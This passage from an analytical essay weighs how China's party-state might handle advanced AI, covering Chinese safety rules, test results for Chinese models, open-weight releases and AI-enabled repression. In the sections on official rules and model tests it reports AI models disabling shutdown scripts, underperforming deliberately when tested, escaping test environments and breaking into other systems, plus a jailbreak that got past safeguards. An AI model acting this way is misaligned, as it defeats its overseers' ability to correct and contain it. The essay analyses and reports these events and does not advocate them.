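Others have reasoned similarly. According to the South China Morning Post, Elon Musk says he warned senior Chinese leaders in 2023 that a superintelligence could usurp the Communist Party's power, and he thought the point resonated. The physicist Max Tegmark sees little incentive for China to build AGI. The Strategist's *To win the AI race, China aims for a controlled intelligence explosion* suggests that the technology's unforeseen consequences may be more than the party-state can tolerate. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) adds that the usual tools of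 a police state would fail against an autonomous AI because interrogators could not frighten it into confessing or obeying.

This argument holds even if the Chinese Communist Party cares only about power, because the Party would still have a strong reason not to create something that could take that power away.

But the details of Shih's account of these restraints are less reassuring. When Patel asked what would make officials shut a model down, Shih's example was a model that produced material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, faster than the censors could remove it. A model that deceived its testers or copied itself to another server might never write a forbidden sentence. The China Media Project similarly notes that Chinese standards for "AI safety" include filtering information for political reasons. Officials who are good at catching subversive text may not know how to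 recognise a dangerous model.

Rulers also fear falling behind. Shih says Xi Jinping personally wants to win the technological competition with the United States. He agrees that the response to DeepSeek's success was very enthusiastic, with big technology companies adopting its models as fast as they could. An analyst quoted in Newsio's *China's AI balancing act* (2024), a repost of a CNBC story, would not count on China to limit its own AI capabilities out of fear. Leaders who believe they control an AI will see it as an asset, so Shih's argument predicts caution only if they recognise that the system could become a power of its own.

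Shih is an expert on how the Party works, and the motive he describes is plausible. But the evidence that this motive would stop a valuable AI project is thin, and consists mostly of a speech and an analogy with internet censorship.

### Why bad news may not reach the top

People with the power to stop a deployment won't use it if they don't know that anything is wrong. Shih describes why this might happen in China. The members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's highest body, were once formally equal, and they sometimes overruled the general secretary. Xi has moved many decisions to smaller groups in which he outranks nearly everyone, and Shih says no one there would dare to disagree with him.

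The same problem exists at lower levels of government. *Juking the Stats* explains that central governments use economic statistics as an easy way to judge local officials, which gives the officials a reason to falsify them. The first weeks of COVID-19 showed how dangerous this can be. China had built an online system for reporting diseases after the SARS outbreak of 2003, but officials in Wuhan did not use it. They punished the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a SARS-like illness, and reported no new cases until important local political meetings were over.

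Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue in *Spirals of Delusion* that AI could make rulers' information even worse. They describe political systems as feedback loops. Elected governments learn about their mistakes from votes, opposition parties and the press, while autocrats rely on poor substitutes such as secret opinion surveys. Machine learning doesn't solve this problem because it learns from data that the regime has already distorted. If police train a system on arrest records, for example, it will flag the groups they already arrest most often. More arrests then appear to confirm the prediction, and nobody is free to object.

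That essay offered little direct evidence, and Farrell later called its arguments "plausibility claims". Eddie Yang, then a doctoral student, ran the first serious test. As Farrell (2023) recounts in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and scored them with a model that a Chinese social media company had used to detect politically sensitive content. In Yang's conference paper *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the AI censored less accurately as repression increased, especially during political crises. People who censor themselves leave few examples of dissent for a model to learn from, so it is less accurate when they suddenly speak out.

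More data of the same kind barely helped, but Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where users could speak freely, improved the model significantly. *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts, 2023) therefore describes how censorship and propaganda influence AI built in democracies, while free speech in democracies improves the tools of repression. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that using foreign posts also has limits, and that users keep inventing puns and euphemisms to evade detection.

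*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes a problem that would remain even with honest data. If ten people in a city of a million are real threats to the regime, a system that classifies 99% of people correctly will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people (1% of 999,990). The police can raise the threshold for suspicion and miss real opponents, or lower it and anger thousands more innocent people.

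The result depends on the error rate, so Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they say that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. If the system wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 100,000, the police would have about ten false alarms alongside the ten real opponents. But such accuracy may be unattainable when opponents are actively hiding. Even a very inaccurate system might not restrain a dictator who doesn't mind arresting innocent people.

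Yang's experiment also tested a censorship tool, not a frontier language model trained on text from around the world. But frontier models absorb some propaganda too. UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* summarises a 2026 study in Nature that put political questions about China to commercial chatbots in Chinese and English. Human raters judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. A Chinese official who consulted one of these chatbots might get a milder version of what subordinates already say.

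In Rory Truex's interview *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, however, Margaret Roberts, Yang's co-author, said that with machine surveillance a government might no longer have to depend on human informants with their own interests. Jennifer Pan, a political scientist at Stanford, replied that nobody yet knows the net effect, because AI also produces much more information to sort through.

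To guard against loss of control, though, rulers mostly need information about the AI, not about their citizens. The engineers who test a dangerous model are the people most likely to notice the danger, but they may fear punishment for delaying an important project. None of these studies tested whether engineers' warnings reach rulers. There is some historical evidence, but it comes from other technologies.

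### What governments did with earlier technologies

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons. It then secretly expanded its weapons programme. From 1973 Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines, developed biological weapons for the military, and the programme grew to employ tens of thousands of people. The treaty had no inspections. Western governments suspected violations but learned the programme's full scale only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

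In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated medical records. Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992. In the United States, by contrast, after thousands of sheep died in a 1968 accident near an army testing ground for nerve agents in Utah, press coverage and congressional hearings added to the pressure on the government. President Nixon renounced biological weapons the next year.

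The Soviet programme is a strong precedent for recklessness in secret but a much weaker one for aggression, because as far as anyone knows, Moscow never used these weapons in a war. It may have held back for fear of retaliation, though that fear didn't stop it from developing them.

Chernobyl is the hardest case for Shih's argument, because no Soviet leader wanted a reactor to explode, yet fear of disaster did not produce enough caution to prevent it. *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, 2023), by Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, attributes the 1986 disaster to a flawed design and operators' mistakes, made worse by "authoritarian crisis bungling". Reactor specialists had known for years that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the reactor's power, but nobody had clearly warned the operators on duty. After the explosion, officials waited about 36 hours to evacuate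 the nearby city of Pripyat, and the Soviet government disclosed the accident only after a Swedish power station had detected the radiation.

Drexel and Kelley conclude that the danger of AI accidents is most severe in China because of Beijing's lax approach to hazards and its mismanagement of crises. But organisations in democracies hide technical problems too. The company that ran Japan's Fukushima plant admitted in 2002 that it had falsified safety records, and a parliamentary inquiry called the 2011 disaster there man-made. The inquiry came too late to prevent the accident, but it was independent and public, which helped Japan learn from it.

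The case of the Chinese scientist He Jiankui supports the optimists. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. A court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019, and China later made it a crime to implant edited human embryos. A government that wanted to win regardless of the consequences might have protected him.

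However, this was an easy case because He Jiankui had little power, had forged his ethics approval and had embarrassed China abroad. After an American magazine revealed the experiment, the website of People's Daily briefly praised it as a breakthrough before the authorities acted. The case shows that Beijing can enforce limits on a scientist who breaks the rules, but it is weak evidence of whether Beijing would accept limits on a project of its own.

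The United States is the clearest case of a government with a new weapon and no rival able to retaliate in kind. In August 1945 it dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, killing an estimated 110,000 to 210,000 people. American scientists had been careful about the most extreme accident, and before they tested the first bomb in July, they did calculations that satisfied them that a nuclear explosion could not ignite the atmosphere.

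The usual democratic restraints had little effect. Voters and journalists did not know about the bomb, and most members of Congress had funded it without knowing what it was. Some scientists did speak up. A committee led by James Franck proposed a demonstration on uninhabited land, and 70 scientists signed a petition by Leo Szilard that probably never reached President Truman. After Nagasaki, Truman ordered that no more bombs be dropped without his express permission.

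Public opinion became a stronger restraint once people knew what the bombs had done. When Truman suggested in 1950 that he might use atomic weapons in Korea, the American public and US allies were immediately alarmed. By then the Soviet Union also had the bomb, so it is hard to separate the effect of public opinion from fear of retaliation. Still, 1945 suggests that elections and a free press do little to restrain the use of a weapon the public doesn't know exists.

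### Two governments with the same model

Two hypothetical governments own identical copies of a powerful, untested model. They have equally good engineers and face the same nuclear-armed rival, which is a few months behind them. One answers to voters and courts, and the other is a dictatorship.

The clearest difference would be in repression. If the model works, the dictator can use it against opponents without anyone's approval, and fear of losing power is a reason to do so quickly. An elected leader might be tempted as well, but opponents could sue, publicise the abuse or win the next election. These checks can't be taken for granted, however. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), which compared AI systems under different regimes, found that the features that enable authoritarian practices, such as centralised data and gaps in oversight, did not correspond neatly to regime type.

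The two governments would differ less in how readily they attacked a rival, because the rival could retaliate against either. The dictator would still have fewer people to persuade before attacking, and would be more likely to have bad information about the enemy. Farrell, Newman and Wallace suggest that Vladimir Putin invaded Ukraine after misjudging both Ukrainian morale and Russia's own strength. If the rival could not retaliate, the elected leader might not hold back either. The United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan in 1945, when Japan had none to use in return.

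Recklessness is the hardest to predict. Suppose the model has a serious fault that only a few engineers have noticed. The chance that the government stops in time is the chance that its leaders hear about the fault, multiplied by the chance that they act if they do.

Shih's argument is about how likely a leader is to act on a warning. A dictator who learns that the model might escape control has a powerful motive to stop it and needs nobody's permission, so suppose the chance of acting is 90%. An elected leader might worry about investors and the next election, so suppose it is 50%. The research on information is about how likely the warning is to reach the leader. Suppose it reaches the dictator 40% of the time and the elected leader 80% of the time, since engineers in a democracy can also go to the press. The dictatorship then stops the model in 36% of cases (0.4 × 0.9) and the democracy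 in 40% (0.8 × 0.5).

These numbers are invented, but they show how Shih and the critics could both be right while the two governments are almost equally reckless. Small changes would reverse which government is more reckless. If the dictator set up a channel for engineers to report faults without fear, and 60% of warnings got through, the dictatorship would stop in 54% of cases. If the democracy classified the model and prosecuted anyone who spoke about it, its leaders might hear only half of the warnings, and it would stop in 25% of cases.

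## China's AI safety rules and how its developers test and release models

Chinese regulators and companies have already decided how to test and release hundreds of AI models. Those decisions can be used to check the claim that China is reckless with AI, though they are better evidence about developers and regulators than about the Politburo.

### What the binding rules require

China's main rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. A company must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before it can offer a chatbot to the public in mainland China.

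The assessment is mostly about content. In 2024 TC260, the standards committee that works under the CAC's guidance, set out how companies should test their models. A company needs a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it is asked. It must also refuse no more than 5% of a second set of acceptable questions, so a company can't pass with a model that refuses everything. Political content heads the list of forbidden material. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) concludes that control of politically sensitive content has been the main purpose of China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns.

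The government does enforce these rules. In 2023 Chinese companies held back chatbots for months until the CAC had finished writing the rules, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. In April 2026 the CAC began a national campaign against AI products that break the rules, including unregistered models. In the first phase, regulators acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and agents and took down nine open-source datasets, according to Iran's Mehr News. So Beijing can stop a company from deploying AI, and is willing to when it cares about the danger.

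The newest rules go beyond chatbots. In April 2026 five government departments issued regulations on AI companions, which require security assessments and ban virtual partners and family members for children. In May the CAC and two ministries issued guidelines on agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Outlook India reports that developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk.

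Much of this will bind companies only once regulators write the detailed standards. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* explains that sectors such as healthcare and public safety will face mandatory standards, registration and product recalls, while low-risk sectors will regulate themselves. Regulators are drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which would be the world's first, according to Brian Tse, head of Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore. The same guidelines set a 2027 adoption target similar to the AI+ policy's, so the government wants companies to deploy agents quickly as well as safely.

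| Measure | Date | Legal force | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI rules | August 2023 | Binding | Content of public services |
| AI companion rules | April 2026 | Binding | Dependence and harm to children |
| Agent guidelines | May 2026 | Partly dependent on later standards | Misbehaving agents, and faster adoption |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | Yearly since September 2024 | Advisory | Nearly all AI risks, including loss of control |
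| Xi Jinping's speech | July 2026 | Political direction | Development, security and human control |

China's published binding rules would do very little if the government took a powerful model for its own use. The 2023 rules exempt organisations that develop or use a model without offering it to the public, so a company or ministry could train a dangerous model and run it on its own servers without registering it. No published AI safety rule restricts the army, though it may have secret internal rules. The agent guidelines might eventually apply to some police systems, because they treat public safety as a high-risk sector. At the United Nations in September 2026, the Chinese diplomat Sun Lei urged governments to be cautious with military AI, but his statement did not commit China to anything.

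### What officials say about loss of control

China's advisory documents cover much more than its laws. The first version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 published in September 2024, said future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence. It recommended "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. These measures resemble the brakes Victor Shih expects the Party to want. The 2025 version also advised developers to exclude sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from training.

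TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published on 14 September 2026, treats loss of control as a present problem. It cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being tested, or broke out of a test environment and into real computer systems. It warns that AI has begun to accelerate its own improvement, perhaps beyond what people can foresee or control. Chinese officials who work on AI safety evidently know about dangers other than subversive text. But TC260 also calls innovation and development the first priority, and its list of safety risks includes foreign export controls.

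None of the three versions of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* is law. The AGORA database of AI policies lists version 1.0 as applying mainly to the private sector and not to government. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar in Beijing, told the Chinese television programme *News 1+1* (2026) that version 3.0 isn't mandatory but that regulators can use it as a standard for judging companies.

Sheehan and Singer think China will turn this kind of advice into binding standards much faster than the United States would. TC260 drafted a plan for such standards only four months after the first framework. They also think the 2025 version was meant mainly for a domestic audience, because the CAC released it during a national cybersecurity week rather than at the UN meetings a week later. That makes it a more credible sign of what officials think.

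However, the resulting standards and laws, which Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* has followed closely, have so far mostly concerned familiar harms. China's first national standards on AI security covered only current harms, a standard on emergency response mentioned frontier risks only briefly, and a revised Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI that created no new legal requirements. China still has no general AI law, although a foreign ministry official said in August 2026 that the country was speeding up research into one.

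Xi Jinping said at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 that AI should always remain under human control, and he called for better measures against loss of control. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, writes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that this was his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. Officials in a one-party state treat a leader's speech as guidance on what to work on, so his remark matters more than a similar one by most elected politicians would.

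It is less clear what Xi meant by control. Arcesati points out that in Chinese policy the word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The Carnegie Endowment found that senior leaders who spoke of "controllable" AI in earlier years mostly meant national security. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) also encouraged open source and the use of AI in every sector. A major state-affiliated think tank had recently ranked loss of control over AGI as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

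### How Chinese models do in safety tests

The evidence against Chinese developers is much stronger than the evidence against the officials who wrote the rules. Anthropic reports that 3 of 13 leading laboratories had published safety evaluations and that none had disclosed tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Both findings concern published results, so they don't distinguish laboratories that test in private from those that don't test.

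Tests by outsiders avoid that problem. In the best-known one, by CAISI, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of malicious requests and American models with 8%. To pass China's content test, a chatbot has to refuse at least 95% of forbidden questions. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because CAISI used a jailbreak, which is wording meant to get past a model's safeguards, and the content test uses plainly worded questions. Still, Chinese developers evidently can train a model to refuse when a regulator checks for it.

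An independent assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, published in April 2026, found a similar weakness. According to Anthropic, the model failed to refuse CBRN-related requests far more often than American frontier models.

In July the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested its successor, Kimi K3, on hacking. One test asked models to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% and never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models gained it in 20 of the 41 cases on average. In the other test, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself if someone gave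 it a way in.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The tests don't show how American safeguards compare, because the testers had switched off the American models' outer protections to measure the models' full ability. Those protections are on in the public versions.

An American company, Frontier Security, ran the test that led to reports in August that Kimi K3 had escaped from a British government test environment. The company used free software from the UK's AI Security Institute, which took no part in the test (Insurance Journal, 2026). The institute said that the company had offered no evidence for its account and that the trouble came from how it had set up the software. Kimi K3 did not try to break into other organisations' websites, unlike models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in incidents that came to light in the weeks before. If the company's account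 is right, it is a warning about Kimi K3, but it can't show that Chinese models are harder to contain than American ones.

Most of these evaluators are American or British, and Anthropic competes with the companies it criticises, but evaluators elsewhere have found similar results. SaferAI, a French non-profit, evaluated Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in August. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model was only a few months behind the best American models in ability but far behind in safety. The state-affiliated Chinese think tank that gave loss of control a low priority also tested coding models and found most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

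Concordia AI, which has the most useful data on trends, gives each model a risk index that combines what the model can do with how well its safeguards work. In *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, the GPT and Claude models had consistently low indices, while those of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose sharply and then fell. The fall suggests that Chinese developers can improve their safeguards fairly quickly. But the highest index for loss of control had risen by 50% in a year. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving across the industry, while safety against loss of control was stagnating. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold.

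Several Chinese companies have since become more careful. Between September and October 2026, Concordia AI reported that Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, Moonshot curbed Kimi's use for cyberattacks and ByteDance set up a new safety department. Tang Jie, Z.ai's co-founder, told employees in July that the company would invest in "extreme safety governance", including billions of dollars for research on how AI makes decisions (Mint, 2026). He also announced a two-year project to build AI that can improve itself, which is one of the most dangerous things a developer could attempt. It is too early to tell how much of the promised safety money Z.ai will spend.

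### Why publishing the weights counts as deployment

Chinese companies' most distinctive practice is publishing the weights of their best models. This is the least restrained kind of deployment, in the sense that the developer gives up all later control over who uses the model and for what. It cannot monitor other people's copies for misuse, ban their users, repair their safeguards or withdraw them, all of which it could do if it had kept the weights private. Users can also remove the safeguards with some further training.

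*Red Lines* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls Chinese AI a serious and growing threat to US national security and counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable open-weight systems. Chinese officials at TC260 accept part of the criticism, saying that users may remove or weaken an open model's safety mechanisms and that nobody can repair every copy at once. TC260 also criticises closed models, because their developers design the safeguards alone and outsiders can hardly audit them.

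The usual defence of open weights is based on that second complaint. Independent researchers can examine an open model's internals for hidden faults and test it for as long as they like, and security teams can adapt it and run it on their own machines. In July 2026, agents that had escaped from OpenAI's tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the intrusion after more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful.

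This is a good example of the benefit, but defenders could get much of it from a model released only to trusted security teams. Such a scheme would leave out small organisations that developers overlook, and it would still rely on the developer's judgement. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a compromise in which developers would decide how openly to release a model based on how safe it proved in tests. Under that rule, the complaint against Chinese companies would be that they publish weights without showing that doing so is safe. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes one such case, in which DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models without presenting evaluations comparable to those a rival had presented for a similarly capable model.

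Companies in democracies also support open weights. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* lists Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta among more than a hundred companies that signed an open letter in favour. Open release is also hard to reconcile with the fear that Beijing will keep a decisive weapon to itself.

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, asks why Beijing lets companies release open-weight models when it could easily stop them. Open models help Chinese companies attract users, investors and staff, and they undercut expensive American services. Other people can also run them on their own hardware, which helps companies that are short of chips.

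Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change Beijing's policy on open-weight releases. The strongest models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware, and the state watches the platforms dissidents would have to use to reach people. A serious cyberattack or a demonstration that a model could help make a new pathogen seems more likely to change the policy. Even then, officials might require better safeguards and let the releases continue. China's new limits on exporting AI have not ended open-weight releases. Developers may also keep models closed for commercial reasons, as Alibaba probably did with the strongest version of Qwen 3.6. It went back to publishing its top models with Qwen 3.8.

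Beijing therefore shares responsibility for these releases. It has judged the risk acceptable for models at today's level. That judgment may have been reasonable for Kimi K3, which was well behind the best American models at hacking, but it would be much harder to defend for a model that could reliably break into well-protected systems.

### Why Chinese developers test less

One explanation is that companies test for what the state checks. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that Chinese experts and people in the industry are occupied with chip restrictions, registration and content compliance. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group writes in DigiChina that China imposes only modest requirements on the underlying models. CAICT, a government research institute, launched assessments in 2026 and invites companies to register for them. If this explanation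 is right, developers can be expected to test much more for loss of control only once the agent standard becomes mandatory.

Another explanation is that Chinese companies can't spare the chips or staff for safety testing. DeepSeek has far fewer staff than Anthropic, and at the Shanghai conference in July, Sixth Tone found companies mainly trying to stretch their computing resources and make AI cheaper to run. If so, rich companies should test more than poor ones. Alibaba doesn't fit this pattern, because it is one of China's richest technology companies and released models without comparable evaluations. Neither does Z.ai, which is small but has made some of the largest promises on safety. A shortage of staff is a better explanation for the lack of long, specialised studies than for a model that complies with 94% of malicious requests.

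Chinese researchers' own explanation is that they trail the frontier and so have seen fewer dangers. Zilan Qian told Mint that people at American laboratories may see more dangerous things because progress there is faster. Several Chinese experts told Webster that if AI produces some extraordinary danger, the Americans will probably encounter it first, and China will have time to react. Lu adds that Beijing gave the safety of Chinese models a low priority while they lagged, and began to talk about it more as they caught up.

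Being behind can't be the whole explanation, because Chinese developers haven't done what American ones did when their models were equally capable. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published the results of safety tests, including one on whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. Chinese models had reached GPT-4's level by the end of 2024, yet most of the 13 laboratories still had no published results in 2025. A Chinese developer could fairly argue that it had no need to repeat tests for dangerous abilities that an equally capable American model had passed. But that argument doesn't apply to tests of safeguards, because whether a model refuses harmful requests depends on how its own developer trained it. Qian suggests a further reason, that Chinese researchers don't have the same culture of evaluating a technology's effects on society.

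Z.ai's case is the closest thing so far to a test of whether Chinese developers become careful once they believe their models are dangerous. After Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, an alarmed Beijing pushed Chinese companies to match it. Z.ai said in August that it had done so, and by September it was releasing GLM-5.3 in stages. The staged release looks like such caution, but pressure from the regulator could explain it just as well. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, had called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape from test environments and attack real systems.

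Records of private tests would be better evidence, because they would show whether Chinese laboratories look for dangers and keep the results to themselves. Comparing companies with equally strong models but very different budgets would help isolate the effect of resources. Separating the regulator's influence from that of experience would require a case in which a developer found a dangerous ability before any official had asked about it, and then either delayed the release or went ahead.

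The cause of this carelessness matters for premise 3 because the explanations lead to different forecasts. If the cause is state policy, Beijing could order developers to be more careful, as it did with political content. If the cause is a shortage of chips and staff, the carelessness may last as long as the shortage. If Chinese developers are careless mainly because they are behind, they should become more careful as they approach AGI. But a follower can wait for someone else to discover the dangers, and a Chinese developer that took the lead would lose that protection.

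## Advanced AI as a means of repression

Authoritarian governments already use AI against their own citizens, so repression is easier to study than recklessness or aggression. Few people doubt that these governments would use better AI in the same way. The dispute is about premise 4, namely how much harsher they would become and whether their citizens could ever remove them from power.

### The enforcer argument

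Dictators depend on police, soldiers, censors and clerks to read people's messages, delete forbidden posts and guard prisons, and any of these people might refuse an order, change sides or leak what they know. A sensible dictator therefore avoids orders that could provoke a mutiny. If obedient AI did the enforcers' work, the dictator could give such orders safely, which would make the regime harsher. The regime would also last longer, because coups and revolts usually succeed only when soldiers or police stop obeying.

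Enforcers can hold a ruler back only if enough of them refuse at the same time. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany, and the police and soldiers assembled to stop them let them pass. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. In Beijing that May, General Xu Qinxian had refused to lead the 38th Army against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The authorities imprisoned him, and in June his army helped to crush the protest under another commander.

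A regime can become harsher as soon as AI makes it easier to watch and punish people. Becoming almost impossible to overthrow would take more automation, because AI would have to replace most of the people who carry weapons. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, Dario Amodei's 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology" lists mass surveillance, personalised propaganda, AI strategists and swarms of autonomous weapons as possible tools of oppression. His main worry about the weapons is that there would be too few "fingers on the button", so a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. Mass surveillance already exists, but no government has a drone army that could police a country.

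### Facial recognition and unrest

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best measurement so far of how AI aids political control. It matches reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with purchasing records, which include about 28,000 contracts between security agencies and facial-recognition companies.

They first tested whether unrest leads police to buy the technology. They compared each prefecture, an administrative area below a province, with itself over time. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much something typically varies), purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. An economic slump or another change might have affected both unrest and purchases, so they repeated the test using only the unrest they could predict from local weather on days when people were protesting elsewhere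 in China. This gave a larger effect of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

Testing whether the purchases worked is harder because police buy most where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition look like a cause of unrest. The team instead checked whether weather that normally makes unrest more likely had less effect where police had already bought more AI. A one-standard-deviation increase in facial recognition reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter, and by more than half where police had also bought more high-resolution cameras. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies made no clear difference, so the result probably isn't just a sign of richer or better-run cities.

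Police departments that bought the technology also hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is direct evidence that AI can replace some enforcers. But it concerns ordinary local unrest, and a reduction of a quarter is far from an end to revolts. Places that bought more AI may also have differed in ways the tests didn't account for. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

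Repression also benefited the companies and helped pay for better technology. Within two years of its first security contract in a restive area, a typical company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49%. These included commercial products, and the company became three times as likely to start exporting.

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI from 2008 to 2021. China sold the most, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. China's sales leaned towards autocracies and weak democracies by about 22 percentage points, after accounting for its exports of other advanced technology. American sales showed no such bias. Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy from China in years when they had unrest.

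Their elections tended to become less fair at around the same time, but the purchases may not have caused this, since a ruler who is tightening control might both buy cameras and rig elections. Buying surveillance AI isn't proof of repression either. Mature democracies averaged 18 deals each, compared with 8.5 for the other countries, partly because they are richer. The data mostly cover deals that companies announced, and don't show how police used the equipment.

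### Xinjiang

Anthropic argues in *2028* that AI tools enabled repression in Xinjiang, the home region of most of China's Uyghurs, on a scale that humans alone could not have achieved. Police there used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combined data from cameras, checkpoints, phones and police files to flag people as suspicious. According to a leaked police bulletin that journalists published in 2019, the system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", their name for the internment camps, and criminally detained another 706.

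Anthropic is probably right about the scale, but the campaign also required many people. Xinjiang advertised about 90,000 police and security jobs in the year from August 2016. Officers staffed checkpoints, searched homes and guarded the camps. *AI-tocracy* reports a drop in police hiring, which is compatible with Xinjiang's expansion if AI makes each officer more productive. A city content with its current level of control can then employ fewer officers, while a government that wants far more control may still employ more.

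OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a ChatGPT user, probably connected to a Chinese government body, who wanted help with a proposal for a warning system. The system would compare transport bookings with police records to detect travel by "high-risk" people whom the police associated with Uyghurs. OpenAI could not confirm whether anyone had built it.

### What language models have added

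Police can use facial recognition to identify who was in a square. Governments can use language models to read what people write, which used to require large teams of analysts and censors. A report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute found that China was using AI to automate censorship, predict demonstrations and monitor the moods of prisoners. But *China’s censorship and surveillance were already intense. AI is turbocharging those systems* (Yeung, 2025) notes that the most advanced uses were in large cities such as Beijing and Shanghai, and that poorer areas could not yet match them.

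The most detailed evidence comes from the companies that make the models officials have used. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese religious-affairs intelligence unit that has gone from many teams of analysts to a single office, which uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. In Iran, a unit used Claude to analyse hundreds of thousands of social media posts and choose 39 opposition accounts to monitor. A consultant for Mali's security authorities used Claude to design a system that could intercept communications on every mobile network in the country.

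Another operation targeted Uyghurs in Syria. The operator, who worked in Chinese and knew no Arabic, had Claude draft messages in the local dialect and translate the replies. Claude also helped turn messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups into profiles of people who might be open to recruitment, including some with relatives still in Xinjiang. It refused several other requests, including for help with covert interrogation. Elsewhere, Chinese operators' targets included Catholic cardinals, Tibetan organisations and Falun Gong practitioners, according to Human Rights in China's monthly *Digital Rights Report* (2026).

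Some operations remain labour-intensive. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who edited reports on "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad. According to the user, one province had 300 operators and others had similar teams. The operators used fake accounts and false complaints to platforms, and in one case spread a fake obituary of a living dissident. They also ran Chinese models on their own computers. One unit made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, but fewer than 150 got over 300 shares or comments. Some dissidents nonetheless reportedly became less active or gave up.

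These reports have weaknesses. Each company sees only its own users and chooses which cases to publish, and both want the United States to stay ahead of China. Many details come from officials who had reason to exaggerate their success to their superiors. But OpenAI's investigators found public posts that matched several of the user's claims, including a rare hashtag. *Suspected Chinese government operatives used ChatGPT to shape mass surveillance proposals* (Lyngaas and Sciutto, 2025) reports that China's embassy in Washington responded to OpenAI's 2025 findings by rejecting "groundless attacks and slanders".

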